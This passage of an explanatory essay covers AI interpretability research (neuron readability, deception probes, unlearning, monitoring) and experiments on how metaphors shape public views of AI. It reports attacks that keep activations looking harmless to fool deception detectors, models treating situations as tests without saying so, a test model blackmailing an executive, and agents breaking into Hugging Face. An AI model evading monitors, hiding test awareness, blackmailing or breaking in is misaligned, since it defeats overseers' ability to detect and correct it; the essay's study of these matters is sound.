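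Other groups have reached similar results on tasks that don't involve harmful intent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values, and these versions scored almost as well on several common measures. Other researchers applied sparse autoencoders to untrained networks with random weights and found that the usual summary scores often couldn't show whether a feature came from learning.

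Brain imaging has had the same trouble. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what they were feeling. When the researchers didn't correct for the thousands of places they had tested, part of the salmon's brain appeared to respond. Neuroscientists kept scanning, but the study helped persuade them to make this correction. The equivalent for sparse autoencoders is to compare every result with one from a random network or a simpler method.

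### Reading single neurons again

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had been wrong to abandon single units. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that in one open language model roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. Each unit has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples of superposition and now thinks he and his colleagues misread them. He thinks many units that appear to mix different jobs have expanded from one job to related ones, as when a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

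The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer matters. Cammarata says so in a long note and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of certain activations in one model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what individual units do. Given only a description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the unit would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random text.

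Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic programme, separately reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what makes each unit fire and what it adds to a model's output. One unit added the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and the other about the Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

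If this work holds up, researchers could examine a model directly, without first training an imitation of it, but a large model would still be hard to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many units each needs on every token to keep its prediction error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. At one second per unit, reading through a single token in the largest model would take almost 80 hours. Individual units may well be much more readable than researchers believed, but that doesn't yet explain a large model's behaviour.

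### A scan without known patients

A radiologist can recognise a tumour on a scan because doctors have compared many scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found in the same patients. Interpretability researchers can make few such comparisons, since nobody has an independent list of the concepts or faults inside a commercial model. One solution is to plant a fault. Amodei describes an exercise in which one Anthropic team gave a model a problem and other teams looked for it without being told what it was. Several teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

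This is the best evidence for the scan comparison because it tests whether the tools find a real fault. However, a fault that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by itself in training. Doctors would have a similar worry about a scanner tested only on artificial tumours.

Looking inside a model can also show whether an attempt to change it has worked. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A tester who only asked the model questions could have taken its wrong answers as proof that the knowledge was gone.

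The medical comparison fails when developers use the scan to guide training. A tumour doesn't change in response to what the radiologist can see. But if developers keep retraining a model until the scan no longer detects a fault, they may have removed the fault itself or only the pattern that the scan detects. The scan would look the same in both cases, so developers need at least one test that wasn't used in training.

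What does a clean scan prove? Lindsey and colleagues warn that their methods could easily miss an important computation, so finding nothing wrong would give only a "very modest update" against the possibility that a model is dangerous. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The method would find the danger in 30% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of danger is:

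(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

If the method could find 95% of dangerous models, the same clean result would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.6%. An official who hears that a company scanned a model and found nothing should ask how often the scan finds known faults.

### The lie detector and rare lies

Amodei compares testing a model for deception from the outside to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. The main argument for examining a model's internals is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could produce whatever answers its examiners wanted to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder.

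Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but later rejected its conclusion. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) points out that interpretability has serious weaknesses of its own. Its tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. Researchers who find no sign of deception also can't easily tell whether it is absent or they have missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling it out would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%.

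In the discussion under *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could avoid this problem by running only that part. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20–50% of the very small parts of models they covered. The proposal is logical, but nobody is close to being able to try it.

Nanda is pessimistic about interpretability providing very high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, for AI much more capable than people. He still wants it as one of several imperfect checks. Two checks that each miss 20% of problems will together miss only 4% if their errors are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same problems. Interpretability is therefore valuable to the extent that it catches problems that testing a model's behaviour misses.

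In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, trained a probe to detect deception, using examples of honest and deceptive answers. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

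The reason has partly to do with how rare deception may be. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive. For a million answers:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%. Someone who hears that the detector is "95% accurate" will probably expect nearly all of them to be. If 1 answer in 10 were deceptive, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

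The polygraph, the lie detector that most people have in mind, has the same problem. In a 2003 report, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also implicate about 1,600 innocent people.

The AI detector would still be useful for deciding which answers to review. Reviewers who read only the flagged answers would examine about 1% of all answers and find 95% of the deceptive ones. But a company that punished the model or a user after every alarm would nearly always be acting on a false alarm. Applying a second detector with the same accuracy to the flagged answers would raise the share of correct alarms to about 47%, provided the two detectors' errors were independent.

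These calculations apply only if nobody is trying to fool the detector. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that search for prompts that produce a harmful answer while keeping the activations similar to harmless ones. Against some detectors, the attacks cut the share of harmful answers caught from 100% to zero, and 90% of the attacks still produced a harmful answer.

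Detecting lies is also different from detecting intent. A probe finds a pattern that accompanied deception in its training examples. That pattern might come from a plan to mislead, or from acting a part or writing fiction. Researchers can narrow this down by testing the probe on answers that are false but not deceptive. Calling the probe a "lie detector" suggests that they have already done this.

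### What companies conclude from looking inside

The two best-known interpretability teams have moved away from the full brain scan. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

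Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at understanding models completely and now concentrates on monitoring them and investigating misbehaviour. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less dependable check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies therefore need to examine models' internal workings more than they did in 2025, even though they no longer expect to understand them completely.

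Developers publish system cards, documents about a model's tests, which show how they use the results. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that puts activations into words. One language model is trained to describe an activation in a short text, and another to rebuild the activation from that text. Both models get a higher reward the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

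The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but also easier to over-trust. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation and does not directly require the description to be true, so the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods. A reader who sees only a fluent sentence about what Claude "believed" cannot tell whether anyone has checked it.

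Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much of the company's overall case depends on such evidence. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. None of the claims is that anyone understands how the models work. The company also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

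METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

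The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Their reasoning matters more here than their verdict. An argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm gets weaker as models become more capable. If researchers could show by looking inside a model that it had no harmful aims, that argument would hold even as models improved, but no company can make it yet.

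### Do explanations persuade more than they should?

Neuroscientists had a related worry long before researchers examined the insides of chatbots. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good explanation or a bad, circular one. Half the explanations also included an irrelevant remark about the brain, such as a mention of the frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 81 participants without neuroscience training rated the bad explanations at about −0.7 without the remark and 0.2 with it. The remarks also raised ratings among students taking a neuroscience course, but not among the 48 experts.

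The same year, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in *Seeing Is Believing* that pictures of brains have a similar effect. Students rated the reasoning in short articles slightly higher when the articles came with a brain image than when they came with a bar chart or no picture. One of the articles argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activate the same part of the brain.

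The finding about pictures became popular but has not held up. *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* (2013), by Robert Michael and colleagues, reports ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people in which the image had little or no effect on whether readers agreed with an article. The finding about words has held up better. In 2015 Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues again found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more convincing, and that adding a brain image made no further difference. A later study by Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor suggests that the effect extends beyond neuroscience. People also preferred explanations in other sciences when those explanations included irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology.

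This suggests that a colourful diagram of a network's features is less likely to mislead people about AI than an irrelevant sentence about "internal representations". However, none of these experiments used explanations of AI, and most asked people for ratings, which are easier to shift than decisions.

Experiments on AI explanations have measured their effect on decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some people saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a simple formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. However, they were no more inclined to follow the model when it was right, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them.

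In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews or answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. When the AI also gave an explanation, people were more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, so they did no better than when they saw only the advice and the AI's confidence in it.

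Explanations don't always raise trust, and the apartment study found no general increase, but studies repeatedly find that they fail to help people tell good advice from bad. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found this among professionals when they asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to use descriptions and chest X-rays to diagnose patients with breathing failure. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone over 80, they were right about 62% of the time. Some also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. These areas often had nothing to do with the disease, which should have exposed the error, but accuracy rose only to about 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI model could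 be biased in this way.

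## Experiments that change how AI is described

Experts coined many of the best-known comparisons for AI, such as the jet engine and the brain scan, but people who use chatbots also make up their own. To collect these, Cheng and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans a month in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked for the best metaphor for how AI works and received 11,790 usable answers.

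### What people compare AI to

A program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 20 common metaphors. The table shows some of them.

| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as an engine, calculator or hammer | 10% | No clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
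| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Mirror | 4% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |

None of the 20 groups is for comparisons to a black box, although 2% of people compared AI to an unexplored place, such as an ocean or a jungle. About a tenth of the answers fitted no group, and some of those may have been black boxes. At least one person also understood the engine differently, choosing it because a driver gets more out of a car engine by putting more in. That comparison involves no designer or mechanic, so a speaker who calls AI an engine can't be sure what listeners will infer.

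The researchers measured how human-like an answer made AI sound by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". This test counts "AI is a teacher" as human-like but not "AI is a library". The share of human-like answers rose by 34% over the period. Implied warmth, which the researchers scored by how close an answer's meaning was to words such as "friendly", rose by 41%, while implied competence fell by 8%. These scores reflect associations between words, so someone who calls AI a teacher may not believe it has a mind. The survey also ended before AI agents were widely used.

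People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust in AI, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. But people who already trust AI may choose a flattering comparison. To find out whether a description changes opinion, researchers have to assign descriptions to readers at random.

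### Changing the verbs

Critics of anthropomorphic language worry that people who read that a model "thinks" will misjudge what it can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this on 815 Americans with no training in computer science in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest products on Amazon and films on Netflix.

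The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions, one with as many human terms as possible and one with as few. To remove human terms, they sometimes changed the verb, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also rewrote sentences to present AI as something people use, so "AI creates content" would become "AI is used to create content". One group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and another that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited warnings about the dangers of AI.

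Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 70% of the time, and 10 tosses give 7 heads. The probability of that result is 0.267 for the biased coin and 0.117 for the fair one. The ratio of the two, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor in favour of bias. If 20 tosses gave 14 heads, it would be about 5.2. Hou and colleagues treat values up to 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong. Inverting the ratio gives the evidence for no effect, which an ordinary significance test can't provide.

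When they combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of their 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. The table gives the evidence for no effect on five of the measures.

| What people judged | Both subjects | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether humans may lose control of AI | 7.14 | 1.94 | 4.88 |
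| How much safety testing can achieve | 7.96 | 3.08 | 6.09 |
| How responsible the AI itself is for harm | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |
| Whether AI is good for society | 8.21 | 6.64 | 5.32 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | 1.78 | 0.63 | 3.76 |

The combined figure for loss of control does not rule out an effect for language models. People who read about language models in human terms were 0.12 points more worried, on a five-point scale, than those who read the plain version. For recommendation systems the difference was 0.06 points in the opposite direction, so the two nearly cancel out. The difference for language models could easily be chance, but at about 0.17 standard deviations it is also close to the average effect of a metaphor in the meta-analyses. Only 337 people read about language models, too few for the experiment to reliably detect an effect that small.

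The editing also changed a few facts. In the human version, understanding models is a step towards "controlling future models", and a team at OpenAI is trying to stop a superintelligence "from going rogue". The plain version mentions "improving the reliability of future models" and gives the team's goal as "predictable and reliable outcomes". The small difference in worry may therefore come from these passages rather than the verbs. Even with these changes, the human version didn't make people much more afraid of losing control.

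The experiment's main limit is that the researchers changed verbs and phrases but left the explanatory metaphors alone. Both language-model groups read that nobody fully understands the models, read a researcher's comparison of an uncontrolled model to a very fast car with a shaky steering wheel, and took a quiz with "black-box experiments" as a possible answer. Even the plain version kept "neural network" and "machine learning". The experiment therefore can't show the effect of replacing an engine metaphor with a brain metaphor.

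An earlier study, which measured trust, also found almost no overall effect of human terms. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented 16 AI products and arranged them in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two systems for giving legal advice. They described one randomly chosen product in each pair in human terms and the other in plain terms. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, the 954 participants chose the one described in human terms 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51% of the time. The study would probably have detected an effect of more than two or three percentage points.

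The kind of product mattered more. In the first of two rounds, people picked the human description in 57% of choices between systems that recommend hobbies or investments, but in only 43% of choices between drones. The researchers then changed which human terms they used for each product. People still preferred the human description for personal assistants, but they no longer preferred plain wording for drones. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because there were so many separate comparisons.

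Two participants' comments show that they also considered the consequences of a failure, which the wording did not change. One chose a system for hobbies over one for money because less could go wrong, and another would sooner trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. Participants had to pick one product from each pair even if they trusted neither, which is a weakness of the design.

### What a warning changed

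Hou and colleagues used the group that read warnings to check that their questions could detect a change, which makes a finding of no effect more convincing. The group's 97 members read about catastrophic risks, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and an Anthropic test in which a model blackmailed an executive. Afterwards their confidence in safety testing was 0.32 points lower, with a Bayes factor of 36.87 in favour of a change. In the other four groups it rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points. The warned group was also much more negative about AI's effects on society.

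For loss of control, the result was inconclusive. The Bayes factor was 0.68, which slightly favours no change. This is odd, because the readers had just seen several pages on how people might lose control of AI. The likely explanation is that the researchers asked different questions before and after, to avoid repeating themselves. The earlier statements were easy to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. The later ones were more alarming, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off very advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group:

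| What people read | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human terms | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain terms | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human terms | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain terms | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Warnings about AI | 3.21 | 3.07 |

All five groups started at about the same level, so it is fairer to compare them with each other afterwards. The warned group ended up more worried about losing control than the other four, by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference, but it suggests that the warning affected expectations of control.

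People who read about language models were also more worried afterward than those who read about recommendation systems. After adjusting for how worried they were at the start, the gap was about 0.37 points, three times the gap between describing language models in human terms and in plain terms. The articles on language models stressed that nobody fully understands them, and one of the statements readers were later asked about was that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. Some readers were probably just agreeing with what they had read. Even so, their expectations depended much more on what the articles told them about AI than on whether the articles said a model "thinks" or "processes".

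### Changing the whole description

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues showed Americans either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). All three had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. The rest of the content presented language models as machines with inner mechanics in one video, as tools for particular tasks in another, and as companions with intentions of their own in the third.

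The researchers based the videos on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what a complex thing will do. A chess player facing a computer could predict its moves by working out what its circuits will do, by assuming it will do what its designers built it to do, or by assuming it wants to win. All three can be useful for the same computer, and the player can assume it wants to win without believing it has feelings.

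After the videos, 470 people rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and emotions (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily capacities. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. Viewers had evidently inferred other mental abilities from the ones they heard about, much as Gentner's account of analogy would predict.

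On the same scale, trust in language models averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. This is some evidence against the fear that treating AI as human automatically makes people trust it too much. One reason may be that someone who thinks a chatbot has intentions also wonders whether those intentions are good.

The researchers asked one question that came close to measuring expected control: how confident people were that they could get a language model to do what they want. Confidence averaged 5.39 after the tool video and 5.15 after the machine video, compared with 4.70 for people who watched nothing. So a few minutes of hearing about tools or machines can make people feel more in control, although the researchers did not test whether they had become better at using a model. As in the FrameWorks study, the comparison group received no information, so part of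 the rise may come from learning anything about the subject.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and again found that the companion video raised ratings of mental capacities. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote Theta's answers, and the researchers arranged for some to be wrong and some to contradict themselves. For example, one answer said that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there.

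People chose Theta's answer about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But when an answer contradicted itself, those who had watched the machine video were more likely to reject it than participants overall. They agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants. The small overall effect of the videos surprised the researchers, who found this difference in a follow-up analysis. The result is promising for efforts to get people to check a chatbot's work, but it needs to be replicated.

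Using Theta also weakened the companion video's message. Among people who had watched that video, those who used Theta before rating language models scored them lower on thinking (5.41) than those who gave their ratings first (5.83). People seem to learn something from seeing a system contradict itself that they don't learn from a video.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports an experiment that varied a news article in two ways. The 862 German participants read about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. For half of them the article stressed progress, and for the other half it stressed risks. Depending on the version, the article also described the chatbot in machine-like terms such as precision, in human terms such as empathy, or in neither.

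On a seven-point scale, the table shows how much more people trusted AI than those who read the risk article with neither kind of wording:

| Wording | Risk article | Progress article |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.43 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |

Stressing progress and using machine-like wording each raised trust, but doing both raised it no more than doing one. The researchers had expected machine-like wording to raise trust most in the article about progress. They suggest that only people who had just read about risks needed reassurance. A politician who calls AI precise may therefore affect a worried audience more than a hopeful one.

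Machine-like wording seems to have had its effect through what the researchers call the machine heuristic, people's habit of assuming that machines are accurate and objective. That assumption is usually safe for a pocket calculator but can be badly wrong for a system trained on data, as it was for the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied. A writer who removes human terms to prevent misplaced trust might therefore encourage it in another way.

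In a second experiment, 868 people read an article framed around either progress or risk and then talked to a chatbot. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human face and a warm manner, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a drier style. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai but did not trust it more, and the article's framing made no direct difference to how they judged the chatbot. Trust in both experiments depended much more on people's existing knowledge, use and opinion of AI.

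The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same response to every question in more than one block. That would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so they raised the limit to five blocks before analysing the data. The change was reasonable and they disclosed it, but so many repeated responses suggest that many people were not thinking hard about each question.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in a nationally representative survey in which framing also affected support for policy. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box" when asked about developing, funding and banning it. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film characters had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text.

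Pandora's box is a metaphor about control. In the Greek myth, Pandora opens a container and releases evils that nobody can put back. This describes published model weights fairly well, but not a model kept on a company's own server. The metaphor also implies that the box should stay shut, whereas people who call AI a black box usually want it opened. The experiment compared Pandora's box with "social progress", which promises benefits, so it can't show how much of the difference in responses came from the metaphor and how much came from contrasting bad news with good news.

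### Why the results differ

The figures below are in standard deviations, which makes the studies' results easier to compare. They are approximate because the spread of answers in each study is inferred from its published results.

| What the researchers changed | What people judged | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Human or plain terms for a product (Inie and colleagues) | Which product to trust | 0.04 |
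| Human or plain terms for language models (Hou and colleagues) | Loss of control | 0.17, possibly chance |
| Companion video or any other condition (Chen and colleagues) | Mental capacities | 0.4 |
| Tool or companion video (Chen and colleagues) | Trust | 0.4 |
| Machine-like wording in a risk article (Silva Luna and colleagues) | Trust | 0.4 |
| Warnings or other articles (Hou and colleagues) | Safety testing | 0.6 |

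The effects are larger when researchers change more of the content. "The model processes the problem" and "the model thinks about the problem" describe the same event, and readers can easily treat them as equivalent. In contrast, a video about companions gives people new things to believe, while a warning gives them new evidence. The meta-analyses found a similar pattern in politics, where metaphorical concepts had more effect than metaphorical words.

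The results also depend on what is measured. A video that presents AI as a companion is almost directly about whether AI has intentions, so it unsurprisingly changed answers on that subject. The videos had less effect on behaviour, as people relied on Theta to about the same extent after each one. The effect on expectations of control should fall somewhere between these. Such expectations are beliefs, but a person who hears that AI is a companion still has to infer whether anybody can correct or stop it.

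Experience probably limits these effects too. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, 89% of participants had used a chatbot, so they could compare what they read with what they had seen, as the people who worked with Theta did. Few had seen a company retrain a model or trace its internal computations, so a metaphor might influence beliefs about those processes more. None of the experiments tested this directly.

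### The case for removing human terms

In *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (2026), Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and the linguist Emily Bender propose replacing human terms for AI with more accurate ones. Bender and Inie repeat the argument for a wider audience in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, and ask scientists, journalists and the public to deliberately rephrase their descriptions of AI. They accept that the new wording may feel awkward at first, but point out that people learn language from each other and odd phrases can become normal.

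The evidence that this proposal would change public opinion quickly is weak. Two experiments with almost 1,800 people in total, one of which Inie and Bender worked on, found that changing the terms had little or no overall effect. However, a single reading is a poor test of a habit that would take years to spread, and small effects could build up. Bender and Inie are also especially worried about heavy chatbot users who are prone to delusions, and none of these experiments studied them.

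Another argument for the proposal doesn't depend on persuading the public. According to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, calling an output the system's "judgement" can dilute accountability. Hou and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking people to read short stories in which AI caused harm and rank who was to blame. On average, people blamed the user most and the AI least, and human terms did not reliably change this. But a vague word could still cause trouble in a contract or regulation, where its meaning decides who has to act.

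Inaccuracy is the strongest reason to rewrite a sentence, but plain wording is sometimes less accurate than wording that describes AI in human terms. In the humanlike version of one article used by Hou and colleagues, language models use deep learning to understand how words and sentences work together. The plain version says that deep learning "allows developers to understand how characters, words, and sentences function together". To avoid saying that the model understands, the editors attributed the understanding to developers, even though another article in the same set says that nobody fully understands these models. A reader who believed the plain version would overestimate what developers know.

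AI agents are similarly hard to describe accurately. It would be misleading to say that people used AI agents to break into Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI had asked for a break-in. "The agents broke into Hugging Face" makes software the subject, but it correctly identifies what carried out the break-in. Adding that OpenAI ran the evaluation without adequate precautions would show the company's responsibility without implying that it ordered the break-in.

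Freire and colleagues offer a more workable rule, which is to describe each capacity separately and claim no more than the evidence supports. They don't treat every psychological term as a mistake. They suggest "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue a goal with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. The phrase is clumsy, but it leaves open whether the system has feelings and signals that the tool may take steps nobody chose.

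Glessmer (2026), who writes a blog about teaching, plans to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. The new term draws attention to the seller but conveys little about how the system works. No single noun can convey both, so a writer usually has to decide which one the reader needs to know.

### The missing experiment

These experiments tested the effect of describing AI in human or plain terms, as a companion or a tool, and as progress or a risk. None gave people the same facts about a neural network under the four comparisons that dominate public debate (a black box, an engine, a brain and a mirror) and then asked who could control it. A researcher could write one short account of how developers train, test, correct and stop a model, and give it to five groups. Four groups would each read a version that uses one of the comparisons throughout,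 and the fifth would read a version without a comparison.

If the engine version stated that every part of a neural network has a job, the experiment would be testing the effect of misinformation, because the claim is false. The text should name the engine and compare training to tuning it, for example, but leave readers to think of the designer and the mechanic themselves. The plain version would have to avoid even "neural", "learning" and "training", and could refer to a program with adjustable numbers instead. Comparing the four metaphors with each other as well would keep the result from depending entirely on the plain version.

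Before the experiment, a separate group should say what they would expect of a real engine, brain, mirror or sealed box, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky's volunteers did for a real virus and a real wild animal. That would let the researchers publish their predictions in advance. The main groups would then answer questions about control and assurance that have defensible answers:

- Can a company write a rule into a model's weights that the model will always follow? (No. It can train the model to follow the rule and add filters around it.)
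- If a model has given 10,000 safe answers in tests, can the company be certain that the next one will be safe? (No.)
- If a company retrains a model to correct one answer, could other answers change? (Yes.)
- Can a company switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded? (No.)
- If researchers can explain one safe answer, does that show that the others will be safe? (Not by itself.)

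Participants should also state how sure they are of each answer. Comparing a neural network to an engine might raise both accuracy and confidence, or only confidence. The second result would be a problem for anyone who uses the comparison to reassure a legislator. Every group should get the same questions after reading. If the researchers also want to measure opinions beforehand, they could split the questions into two sets and randomly choose which set each person sees first, to avoid the difficulty with the questions on loss of control.

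The experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

If the effect size d is 0.18, about the average for metaphors in the meta-analyses, the experiment needs 484 people per group, or 2,420 across the five groups. Comparing each of the four metaphors with the plain text makes a false positive more likely than a single comparison would, so a careful researcher would set a stricter significance threshold, which raises the total to about 3,450 people. That is feasible, since Cheng and colleagues surveyed more than three times as many.

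A sixth group could read two of the comparisons together, to test whether seeing a rival metaphor makes people less likely to accept the false implications of each. The researchers should also question everyone again a few weeks later, since a legislator who hears a comparison at a briefing may not vote until long afterwards.

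## Metaphors in hearings, official reports and laws

Legislators hear many of their comparisons for AI from expert witnesses. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. One witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, compared the new systems to bulls in a china shop. He wanted them to pass a safety review before release, as new medicines do. Another witness, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license the most powerful models.

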